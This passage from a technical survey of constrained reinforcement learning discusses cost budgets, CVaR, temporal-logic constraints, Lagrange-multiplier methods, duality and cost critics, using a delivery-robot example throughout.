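For γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, κ is about 1.7, so a target of 1 per cent guarantees only 1.7 per cent. For 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues correct for this by dividing the budget by κ, which leaves d = δγ^T, as if every violation came at the last step. This is 0.0037 for 100 steps but 0.00000044 for 1,000, which is far too strict for a robot whose risks come early. Their experiments nevertheless worked better with a discount and a smoothed cost.

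### Several rules under one budget

The operator adds a second rule, that the robot must never block the fire door, and wants a budget of 0.05 for each rule. If the engineer adds the two costs and sets a single limit of 0.1, a robot that never blocks the door can use the whole 0.1 on the corridor. It can then take the shortcut on every delivery, whereas separate budgets would allow the shortcut on half of them.

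Weights don't solve this, because pooling the costs brings back an exchange rate, this time between rules. If blocking the door costs 10 and a wet parcel costs 1, every blockage the robot avoids allows ten more wet parcels under the same budget.

Quint and colleagues define one limit per constraint, but their Safety Gym experiments put all safety requirements into a single constraint. Separate budgets would need only one more multiplier per rule. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, use one threshold and one multiplier per constraint, and object that existing methods assume the thresholds are known in advance. Their algorithm estimates them from noisy observations, for cases such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic law. Estimating a threshold makes sense if it is a fact about the surroundings, but it can't supply a tolerance that whoever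 wrote the rule hasn't chosen.

Separate budgets add up, so an agent with 200 rules and a budget of 0.01 for each may break two rules per run on average. The designer can instead build one automaton that enters a "violated" state when any rule is first broken and assigns a cost only then. A budget on this cost limits the chance that the agent breaks any rule, but it treats a blocked fire door and a wet parcel alike, and later violations add no cost.

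### Constraints on probability and on the tail

Instead of the average, a designer can constrain other features of the distribution of a run's total cost C. Chow and colleagues study two of them. A chance constraint limits the probability of a high total, Pr(C ≥ α) ≤ β. It is closely related to the value-at-risk, the smallest number that C stays at or below with a given probability, such as 95 per cent. This measure ignores how bad the remaining 5 per cent of runs are. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) fills the gap with the average cost of those worst runs. At confidence level p it is

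CVaR_p(C) = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − p) ]

Robots A and B, which have the same expected count, come out differently on the other measures:

| Measure | A: one violation in 10% of runs | B: ten violations in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any violation | 10% | 1% |
| Value-at-risk at 95% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | 1 | 2 |

A chance constraint that allows violations in at most 5 per cent of runs admits B and excludes A, while a CVaR limit of 1.5 does the opposite. The right choice depends on whether the rule's author minds repeated violations more than isolated ones, which can't be determined from the words "must not". If the automaton adds a cost of 1 only once per run, CVaR adds no information beyond the probability of a violation, because it equals that probability divided by 0.05, capped at 1.

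CVaR is harder to optimise than an expectation. The state has to include the cost so far, because the best action can depend on how close the total is to the tail. The algorithm also has to find ν, not just the policy. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but only to locally optimal policies, whereas the linear program for a finite CMDP finds the best policy overall.

Wachi and colleagues call problems with a constraint on the probability of ever being unsafe "quite challenging" to solve directly, and report that most work relies on approximations or special assumptions. According to *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main obstacle is the lack of a ready formula for how the probability changes with the policy's parameters, so earlier work used a lower bound instead.

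Automaton-defined costs remove part of this difficulty, because the probability of a violation is an ordinary expected cost on product states. This cost is still a sparse signal, since it is incurred at most once per run. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore counts violations, which gives the learner more information than a yes or no. Both costs are zero exactly when a run has no violations, but they differ in what a positive budget allows.

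### Limits on every run or every step

Some rules don't allow even a small chance of exceeding a cost limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until it reaches a charger. The car's average energy use can be below the battery's capacity even if the car runs out on some trips.

Castellano and colleagues therefore cap the damage in every run, with probability 1. An agent under such a cap has to know how much damage it can still afford, so they add the remaining allowance to the state. Suppose the operator accepts two wet parcels per run. The robot may take the shortcut while at least one remains in its allowance, and after that it must take the detour. In general, the smallest allowance that makes action a safe in state s is

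k(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s,a,s′) + min over a′ of k(s′,a′) ]

where damage is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Only the possibility of a transition matters here, not its probability, which makes k easier to learn than an expected cost. For the same reason, a drift with probability 0.0001 counts as much as one with probability 0.1. Wachi and colleagues describe the general trade-off: constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward.

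A designer can also set a limit for each step, either on the expected cost at that step or on the cost itself. This prevents the agent from using its whole budget in one step. But if the expected cost may be 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the expected total can still reach 1, so the step limits must add up to no more than the intended budget for the run.

Wachi and colleagues argue that step limits are more general than a budget for the whole run, because one can rewrite such a budget as a series of step limits. In their proof, however, the limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Fixed limits can't express the same constraint. Suppose the robot makes two trips with a total budget of 0.1, which is enough for the shortcut on either trip but not on both. Limits of 0.1 on each trip would allow both shortcuts, and lower limits would exclude a policy that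 the total budget permits.

### Severity of violations

All these costs treat a rule as either broken or kept. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also measure how far a rule is from being broken or kept. It replaces the basic propositions of LTL with inequalities on measured quantities, and puts time bounds on "always" and "eventually". *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) gives the standard definition of an STL formula's robustness ρ. For an inequality h(x) ≤ b, ρ is the margin b − h(x). "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest margin over the time window and "eventually" the largest. A negative ρ means the formula is violated.

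Under the rule that the robot must not exceed 0.5 metres per second at any of the next ten steps, a top speed of 0.52 gives a robustness ρ of −0.02, and a top speed of 1.5 gives −1. If the cost is max(0, −ρ), the second violation has fifty times the cost of the first, whereas an automaton that only detects violations would assign both the same cost.

A budget on this cost limits expected severity, but again not how often violations occur. A budget of 0.01 allows a violation of size 1 in 1 per cent of runs, or one of size 0.02 in half of them. Because "always" counts only the worst moment, one step at 0.52 has the same cost as ten such steps. A rule that combines speed with distance also compares metres per second with metres, so the designer has to choose a scale for each.

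The agent needs memory here too. Ikemoto and Ushio give it a window of past states instead of an automaton. In their example, a point on a line must visit two regions within every few steps, and its best move from a given position depends on which region it visited recently. The window has to be as long as the formula's time bounds, so a bound of 50 steps requires a window of 51 states. The parcel rule has no time bound, since the robot may carry a parcel for any length of time. No fixed window is long enough for that rule, while the automaton needs three states to track it.

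Ikemoto and Ushio discard severity before computing the signal for the constraint. They replace the robustness of each window with 1 if it is at least zero and with 0 otherwise. A window that barely meets the requirement therefore counts the same as one that meets it comfortably, and a slight violation counts the same as a gross one.

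## Learning with a Lagrange multiplier

Once the designer has chosen a cost and a budget, the agent still has to find a good policy. Where the linear program is out of reach, the Lagrangian lets standard learning algorithms do this by combining reward and cost in one quantity:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of each unit of cost above the budget. A policy that stays below the budget earns a credit at the same rate. The constrained problem is then equivalent to

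max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

because the inner minimum rules out every policy that exceeds the budget. If J_C(π) is above d, raising λ lowers L without limit. If J_C(π) is at or below d, the minimum is simply J_R(π).

Learning algorithms reverse the order, so that they choose a policy for a given λ and then adjust λ. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, and J_R − λJ_C is the ordinary return for the reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can maximise. The highest value of L for a given λ is the dual function:

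D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

D(λ) is never below the best reward achievable within the budget, because the best permitted policy takes part in the maximum and its L is at least its reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. D is convex, since it is a maximum of straight lines in λ, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. Its slope is d − J_C(π_λ), where π_λ is the policy that maximises L. A downhill step of size η is therefore

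λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π_λ) − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from becoming negative.

With an automaton-defined cost, one round of training has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. At each step the program advances the automaton, passes its state to the policy, and records reward and cost separately.
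2. The program averages the total cost of the episodes to estimate J_C.
3. The learning algorithm improves the policy for the reward r − λc.
4. The program updates λ with the estimate of J_C.

In dual descent, step 3 continues until the policy is close to the best one for the current λ. Primal-dual learning improves the policy only once or a few times before each update of λ, which takes much less computation. PPO-LTL, a method for driving agents, applies this kind of loop to traffic rules.

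### The two routes, and why a fixed penalty misses the solution

If the delivery robot takes the shortcut with probability x and has a budget of 0.05, its Lagrangian is

L = 1 + x − λ(0.1x − 0.05) = 1 + 0.05λ + x(1 − 0.1λ)

When λ is below 10, the factor 1 − 0.1λ is positive and the best choice is x = 1. When λ is above 10, the best choice is x = 0, and at λ = 10 the two routes are equally good. The dual function is 2 − 0.05λ up to λ = 10 and 1 + 0.05λ above it, so its minimum is 1.5, at λ = 10. The policy found by the linear program, which takes the shortcut on half of all deliveries, earns the same reward.

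A fixed penalty in the reward can't single out this policy. Any penalty other than 10 leads to the shortcut on every delivery or on none. At exactly 10, every mixture of the routes earns the same penalised reward, so a learner may stop at any x between 0 and 1. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, that optimising a fixed weighted sum of reward and constraint signals need not solve the constrained problem.

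Designers usually find a penalty by trying several values. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) describe this practice for agents that must withstand disturbed inputs in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They interpret the fixed weight on robustness as a Lagrange multiplier held constant during training, and replace it with one that the algorithm adjusts.

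An operator who wants a prohibition needs no such adjustment, because a large enough fixed penalty keeps the robot on the detour. The multiplier helps an operator who wants to allow 5 per cent rather than none. If the task rewards change, the updates also move λ to the new tie without anyone changing a setting.

### When the dual problem has the right answer

The difference between the lowest value of D and the best reward within the budget is the duality gap. It is zero for the robot, but it isn't obviously zero in general, because reward and cost are not concave functions of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is always zero if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, which is Slater's condition. The detour satisfies Slater's condition for a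 budget of 0.05, but no policy satisfies it for a budget of zero.

Their proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. If this function is concave and Slater's condition holds, a known theorem gives a zero duality gap. To show concavity, they take the best policies for two different budgets and average their occupancy measures. As in the linear program, the set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average belongs to some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy meets the average budget and earns the average reward. The best policy for the average budget earns at least as much.

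The averaged policy is usually random, so the theorem requires random policies. A robot restricted to deterministic policies would have to take the detour for a reward of 1, while the lowest value of D would still be 1.5, leaving a gap of 0.5.

Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for policies that a neural network can represent. Let ε be the largest total error in the action probabilities at any state when the network approximates a policy. The gap is then at most

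(B_R + λ B_C) · ε / (1 − γ)

for a single constraint, where B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost of one step and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With both bounds at 1, λ = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 11, on a scale where the return can't exceed 100. The assumption behind it is also demanding. As Paternain and colleagues admit, most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, sometimes with a variance, and so can't approximate every random policy.

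The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a two-action example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the policy must do well in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and vanishes when the interval shrinks to a point. The averaging argument presumably fails because the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost can be different environments, so one occupancy measure no longer describes both.

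Even a zero gap concerns only values and does not identify a policy. The robot's optimal multiplier is 10, and at that value the policy that always takes the shortcut also maximises L. Finding the optimal multiplier is therefore not enough, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the natural inference that constrained learning seems otherwise no harder than ordinary learning. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't identify a policy either. It assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every λ, and it bounds the distance between D(λ) and the optimum. At λ = 9.99, D is within 0.0005 of the optimum, but the policy that maximises L has twice the permitted cost.

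Their experiment has a similar layout to the robot's problem. An agent in a grid world can reach its goal over a safe bridge or by a shorter path over an unsafe one. It must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best path for each λ exactly, the duality gap practically vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly. In both cases the agent ended up taking the safe bridge, although the best permitted policy should use the unsafe one in about 1 per cent of runs. The experiment therefore tests the value of the dual problem, but not whether the method finds the right mixture.

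### Why the last policy oscillates

Suppose the robot's training starts at λ = 9.5 with η = 20 and finds the best policy in each round. The robot first learns to always take the shortcut, so the cost is 0.1 and λ rises by 20 × 0.05 = 1, to 10.5. At this value the robot learns to always take the detour, so the cost is 0 and λ falls back to 9.5. The two policies then alternate forever. Their average cost is 0.05 and their average reward is 1.5, as desired, but neither policy achieves these values on its own. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 10 but doesn't stop the alternation.

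Changing the policy gradually doesn't solve the problem either. In primal-dual learning, x rises as long as λ is below 10, and λ rises as long as x is above one half. By the time λ reaches 10, x may be well above one half, so λ keeps rising. Then x falls, and it drops below one half before λ returns to 10. As a result, x and λ circle the solution, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

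Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* on a problem much like the robot's. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other contributes 1 to a constraint that requires an average of at least 0.7, so the best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating around this policy over 1,000 rounds.

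Averages over training can hide the oscillation. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two measures of total violation. Soft violation sums J_C − d over all rounds, so rounds below the budget offset rounds above it, and a negative total counts as 0. Hard violation sums only the excesses. Over 1,000 rounds of the alternation above, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 500 × 0.05 = 25. They prove bounds on both for their algorithms, but warn that neither bound ensures individual episodes are safe during learning.

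### Averaging, regularisation and control of the multiplier

The oldest guarantees apply to an average of the policies from training, in the form of a mixture policy that draws one of them at the start of a run and follows it throughout. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw. In the robot example, half of the draws would produce a policy with a cost of 0.1. In a small problem, one could average the policies' occupancy measures and compute a single policy with x = 0.5 from the result, but a large neural network doesn't provide a table of occupancy measures to average.

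Regularisation makes the training itself settle. One common addition to L is τ times the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. For the robot, the best x for a given λ is then

x = 1 / (1 + exp((0.1λ − 1)/τ))

Now x falls smoothly as λ increases, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 10. With τ = 0.1, it is 0.73 at λ = 9, 0.5 at λ = 10 and 0.27 at λ = 11. Each λ has exactly one best policy, so when λ converges, the policy now converges too.

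A second term, (μ/2)λ², also damps the multiplier. The update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

which comes to rest where J_C − d = μλ. The policy therefore stays slightly above the budget. With μ = 0.0001 and λ near 10 the excess is 0.001, so the robot takes the shortcut on 51 per cent of deliveries instead of 50. A designer who can't accept this has to lower d accordingly.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the last policy of a regularised method converges. They also analysed an optimistic method, which counteracts the circling by using the latest gradient to predict the next one. It converges faster, but at a rate that depends on the problem. Neither result covers exploration, in which the agent tries actions whose effects it doesn't yet know.

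Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, approached the oscillation as a control problem. The usual λ is a running sum of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control and which tends to overshoot. A PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term. With e_k = J_C − d in round k, its textbook form is

λ_k = max(0, K_I (e_1 + … + e_k) + K_P e_k + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1}))

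The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget, and the derivative term raises it while the cost is still climbing. Both vanish once the cost settles at the budget, so unlike the quadratic term they don't shift the solution. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym. But the controller smooths only λ, so if the learner found the best policy for every λ, the robot would still jump between its two routes at λ = 10.

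### Recent guarantees for the last policy

Theorists now mostly seek guarantees for the final policy. They ask how many gradient evaluations a method needs to bring both the lost reward and the excess cost down to order ε or less. Lu and colleagues compare their method with several others, including those of Müller and colleagues (2024), Montenegro and colleagues (2024), and Mondal and Aggarwal (2026). The table gives the order of the number of evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and how much it grows when ε is halved.

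| Method | Evaluations | Growth when ε is halved | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64-fold | one constraint, coverage |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024-fold | episodes of fixed length |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | 4-fold | coverage, constants that may be unbounded |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | 1/ε⁴ | 16-fold | one constraint, a condition on how the policy depends on its parameters |
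| Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | 11-fold | a good initial policy |

Coverage means that every state has a positive probability of being the first state of a run. Automaton-defined costs don't meet this condition, because every run starts in the automaton's starting state. The delivery robot, for example, never begins a run in "carrying" or "violated". A guarantee that depends on coverage therefore doesn't apply to product states, however the designer chooses the robot's starting position.

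Lu and colleagues remove the assumption but still need Slater's condition, which lets them cap the multiplier. In a simple form of the cap given by Zhou and colleagues, the optimal λ is at most the reward that the best permitted policy gains over a policy with slack, divided by that slack. For the robot this is (1.5 − 1)/0.05 = 10, which equals the optimal λ. An algorithm that doesn't know the best policy has to use a looser cap, such as the largest possible gain divided by the slack. With a gain of at most 1, that cap is 20 for a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 for a budget of 0.001.

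The method of Lu and colleagues converged faster than five others, and without oscillation, on two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states. They chose the starting state uniformly from all states, so these tests don't show how the method performs when the starting states don't cover the whole state space. Their main theorems also use exact values, though an appendix covers estimation errors.

An agent that learns from its own episodes also has to explore. Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee for such an agent and, for problems with a finite table of states, reduce the number of episodes from order 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. They assume Slater's condition and value estimates that err on the high side. They use log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of given features determines the action probabilities. Lu and colleagues extend the work to large state spaces, also with log-linear policies. Mondal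 and Aggarwal allow more general policies, but their condition on the parameters fails even for log-linear ones, as Lu and colleagues point out. None of these guarantees covers the deep networks that practitioners train with the same loop.

### An early experiment with temporal logic

Ikemoto and Ushio tested such networks on constraints in signal temporal logic. Their simulated two-wheeled robot drives in a 4-by-4-unit area containing two target squares, each 1 unit wide. Its reward favours small control inputs, as a measure of fuel, and penalizes leaving the area. One formula requires the robot to keep returning to both squares, taking at most 99 steps for each round of visits. The other requires it to enter one of the squares within 450 steps and stay there for 49 more.

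For the first formula, the constraint signal is −1 for each window of 100 steps without a visit to both squares and practically 0 otherwise. Its discounted sum must be at least −40, so discounted failures can total at most 40 out of a possible 100. The windows at the start contain only the starting position, so they fail until the robot has visited both squares. If this takes 40 steps, then with a discount factor of 0.99 these failures total 33, and the remaining 7 would allow the robot to ignore the squares from about step 270 until the run ends at step 1,000.

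The threshold for the second formula is instead too strict. Each window in which the robot has stayed in one square counts as 1, and the discounted sum must reach 35. To reach 35 in a single stay, the robot has to complete its first successful window by about step 100 and remain in the square until the run ends at step 500. The formula requires only one stay of 50 steps, which may begin as late as step 450. Meeting either threshold is thus quite different from satisfying the corresponding formula, and Ikemoto and Ushio measured the share of successful runs separately. That share rose along with the constraint signal, but they report it only as curves.

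The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a stochastic policy and rewards entropy, with a Lagrange multiplier added. The multiplier started at 1 and had a learning rate 1/30 of the networks' rate. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten training runs. In one version, the agent spent the first 300,000 steps learning only to satisfy the formula, without the fuel reward.

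Without this pre-training, agents took a long time to reach the threshold of −40 for the first formula. A larger multiplier puts more weight on the constraint but doesn't help agents find a way to satisfy it. They rarely satisfied the formula by chance, so the multiplier kept growing until the constraint dominated everything else they learned. For the second formula, they kept fuel use low and remained far below the threshold of 35. With pre-training, agents came close to the threshold in both tasks and then improved their fuel use.

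Ikemoto and Ushio also replaced the window of 100 past states, which has 300 numbers, with the current state and two values that record how recently the robot visited each square. Agents with these five inputs learned the first task, while agents with the full window made no progress on the constraint. The two values serve much the same purpose as an automaton state, so this comparison is better evidence for a compact memory than the Safety Gym results are.

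Ikemoto and Ushio's baselines all used a multiplier too, so the experiment doesn't compare a multiplier with a fixed penalty. They replaced SAC with DDPG and its successor TD3, two algorithms that learn deterministic policies. All three algorithms improved the reward after pre-training, but DDPG fell far short of the threshold for the first formula. Ikemoto and Ushio attribute this to overestimation by DDPG's critics, the networks that estimate future reward and future constraint signal. SAC and TD3 train two copies of each critic to counteract this. When Ikemoto and Ushio removed the second copy from SAC, the agent still came close to the threshold during pre-training, but its compliance got worse once the fuel reward was added.

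## Cost critics and counterfactual updates over automaton states

Agents that learn with a multiplier λ usually have one critic for reward and another for cost. A single critic for r − λc would be simpler, but its estimates would be out of date after every change in λ. Suppose the two critics give the shortcut a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.1. If λ rises from 5 to 15, the agent can lower the combined value from 1.5 to 0.5 at once, while a single critic would have to learn the new value from further experience. A separate cost critic also lets the program compare estimated cost with the budget.

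Like the policy, the cost critic receives the automaton state as an input. Q_C(s,q,a) is the expected discounted cost if the agent takes action a in the product state (s,q) and follows the policy π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q_C(s,q,a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) [ G(q′) + γ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′,q′) Q_C(s′,q′,a′) ], where q′ = δ(q, T(s,a,s′))

The bracket adds this step's cost to the discounted cost expected from the next product state. For a robot at the fork with no other risks ahead, the shortcut has Q_C = 0.1 in "carrying" and 0 in "not carrying".

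A learner doesn't know P, so it uses the transition it has just observed and moves its estimate part of the way towards the result:

Q_C(s,q,a) ← Q_C(s,q,a) + α [ G(q′) + γ Q_C(s′,q′,a′) − Q_C(s,q,a) ]

Here α is a learning rate and a′ is an action drawn from the current policy at (s′,q′).

### Replaying a step from every automaton state

The learner has to discover P, but it already has δ and G because the designer wrote them. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use this knowledge to get several updates from each step. When the environment moves from s to s′, the program reads the symbol σ = T(s,a,s′). For every automaton state q̄, it then computes the next state δ(q̄,σ) and the cost G(δ(q̄,σ)), and updates Q_C(s,q̄,a) as if the agent had been in q̄. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these hypothetical transitions counterfactual experiences. Their machines output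 rewards, but the calculation is the same for costs.

Suppose the empty robot takes the shortcut and drifts into the corridor. The step has a cost of 0, but replaying it from the automaton state "carrying" gives a cost of 1. The robot learns the cost of entering the corridor with a parcel without ever having done so. After 400 empty trips by the shortcut, its estimate of the drift probability has a standard error of 0.015. Reaching the same accuracy while carrying parcels would mean breaking the rule about 40 times. The program must also replay the trips without a drift, or the estimated cost for the shortcut with a parcel would approach 1 instead of 0.1.

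Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if every state-action pair keeps recurring. The proof relies on the fact that the product's transition probabilities come from the environment alone, so a replayed step has the right probability whichever automaton state the program assigns to it. The theorem concerns reward, but the same fact justifies a cost critic's updates.

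In one experiment, a simulated running robot with six joints earned a reward for each lap between two points. With counterfactual updates, it completed an average of 9 laps in 1,000 steps. Without them, the same algorithm did no better than random, even after 30 million training steps. The updates worked well because the robot often reached one point while heading for the other. In a second task, the automaton was a chain of six states with a reward only at the end. The updates did not make rewards more frequent in that task, and the results were unreliable.

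For costs, the equivalent condition is that the forbidden event also happens when it is harmless. If the empty robot never enters the corridor, there are no wet steps to replay.

The method takes more computation because each step produces one update per automaton state. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, average training time rose from 0.9 to 6.3 minutes for single tasks, and from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes when the agent learned ten tasks together. Ten rules of three states each would give up to 59,049 combinations to replay, so a program would have to sample from them.

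### Where replay gives wrong values

Counterfactual updates assume that the machine does not alter the environment's dynamics, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states. If the parcel's weight raises the robot's drift probability from 0.1 to 0.2, data from empty trips will underestimate the cost of loaded ones. With a budget of 0.1, the robot would take the shortcut on every delivery and break the rule on a fifth of them.

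The parcel rule conflicts with the assumption even if the parcel weighs nothing, because only a loaded robot can set a parcel down. When an empty robot tries, nothing happens. Replaying that step from "carrying" would train the critic to predict that a loaded robot can't set its parcel down. So the program may replay movements through the building, but not attempts to pick up or set down a parcel. Adding a parcel sensor to the environment state would make every replayed step correct but useless, because the program would be updating pairs that never occur, such as "no parcel on board" and "carrying".

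*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) explains that when an agent observes only part of its surroundings, a step may be likely in one machine state and impossible in another, so replaying it in the wrong state biases the values. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the dynamics depend on the automaton state by design. Its counterfactual update therefore covers only automaton states with the same transition probabilities, and its main algorithm omits the update by default.

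The end of a run needs similar care. Suppose the operator stops the robot after a violation. A loaded robot's run then ends when it steps into the corridor, so there are no later costs to add, but an empty robot would have carried on. If the environment reports only that the run has ended, the program will leave out later costs for the empty robot too. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by checking separately whether the environment or the machine has reached a final state.

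Replay also doesn't suit on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from complete runs of the current policy. After a replayed step, the rest of the recorded run shows how the robot behaved when empty, not how it would have behaved when loaded. The one-step update above avoids this problem because it takes the next action from the current policy at the replayed state. It can therefore use steps from any policy, as off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, DDPG and SAC do. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), most existing methods for learning under a cost limit are on-policy.

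Replayed violations must also stay out of the estimate of J_C. Suppose that in each round the robot takes the detour with a parcel and the shortcut without one, so it never breaks the rule. If the program counted replayed costs, it would record 0.1 violations per round, which exceeds a budget of 0.05, and raise λ. The higher λ would not change the robot's behavior, because the critic assigns no cost to taking the shortcut without a parcel, and λ would keep rising without limit. To set λ, the program needs the automaton states that the agent actually visited under a policy close to the current one. Li and colleagues take a similar precaution when they decide how much the agent may explore. They compare the limit only with costs from recent steps, not with those from the whole replay buffer, which stores the past steps an off-policy agent learns from.

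### Rare violations and underestimated costs

Reward and cost critics learn in the same way, but errors matter more for cost. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward estimate can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly. The update of λ, by contrast, compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the true cost is 0.06, the estimate is 0.04 and the budget is 0.05, λ falls when it should rise. The argument slightly understates the effect of reward errors, because the agent compares actions by Q_R − λQ_C, so the size of Q_R matters as well as its ranking. But if the critic overestimates the shortcut's reward, the robot takes the shortcut too often, its measured cost goes up, and λ rises to compensate, whereas nothing compensates for an error in the measured cost itself.

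The critic's errors also tend to be underestimates. When λ is positive, the policy favours actions with low estimated cost, and some of these estimates are low only by chance. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The lower estimate is 0.05 three times in four and 0.15 otherwise, so it averages 0.075. The Bellman update then passes this error on to earlier states. Wu and colleagues ran the policy of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier for 100 test episodes and compared the actual costs with the critic's estimates. The critic severely underestimated the costs, and the agent did poorly at meeting its limit.

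Wu and colleagues correct for this with an ensemble of cost critics that differ only in their initial weights. The algorithm uses the mean of the critics' estimates plus k standard deviations as its bound on the cost. If four critics give 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the mean is 0.05 and the bound for k = 2 is about 0.095. A high bound excludes some policies that meet the budget, so they also add a quadratic penalty that steadies training and lets the critics' estimates move closer together. Their agents matched on-policy methods on benchmark tasks with far fewer samples. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of bound for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

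An automaton-defined cost that occurs at most once per run is hard for these corrections to handle. All the critics in the ensemble learn from the same data, so if the data contain no violation, they may all predict costs near zero, and their agreement makes the bound low as well. Li and colleagues use critics that predict quantiles of the total cost, and discard the lowest predictions before averaging. But if a violation has a probability of 1 per cent and the critic has 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest represents the 98th percentile. The correct value of every quantile is then zero, so discarding the lowest ones changes nothing.

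*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) instead keeps a memory of costly regions and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to them, which requires the agent to have been there before. Counterfactual updates can supply examples of violations that never happened, provided the dynamics are the same.

The choice of states at which the critic is evaluated also matters. Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both constrain the average of Q_C over all the states that the policy visits, which is reasonable for costs that recur throughout a run. But if a robot reaches the fork at step 5 of a ten-step run and takes the shortcut, its expected future cost without discounting is 0.1 for the first five steps and 0 for the rest. The average is then 0.05, half the true probability of a violation. The value at the start of the run gives the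 correct probability of 0.1.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) replaces the discounted sum of costs. Its algorithm, ACQL, translates a temporal logic task with both goals and prohibitions into a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts infinite runs that visit an accepting state infinitely often.

For each automaton state, ACQL then extracts a safety condition S(q) and a set of subgoals. It gets S(q) by negating the conditions on transitions to states from which the automaton can never accept. The remaining transitions give the subgoals that would advance the task. For the task "reach goal 1 or goal 2 without entering the unsafe region, then reach goal 3", the first state has goals 1 and 2 as subgoals and "stay out of the region" as its safety condition. The next state has goal 3 as its subgoal and no safety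 condition. The parcel rule would give the safety condition "not wet" for "carrying" and none for "not carrying".

The agent's state includes the current subgoals and the automaton state. Its only reward is 1 for each step near the goal of an accepting state. The agent would rarely reach that goal by chance, so ACQL uses hindsight experience replay. It takes a past run, replaces a subgoal with the place where the agent ended up, and assigns the rewards the agent would have earned if that had been the goal. Counterfactual updates similarly change the automaton state of a past step.

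For safety, ACQL uses the margin m_t = ρ(s_t, S(q_t)), the robustness of the current safety condition. The constraint is

E[ min over t of m_t ] > ℓ

with ℓ = 0 in the experiments. A safety critic Q_S learns this minimum from the target

y = γ_c min( m_t, Q_S(next state and action) ) + (1 − γ_c) m_t

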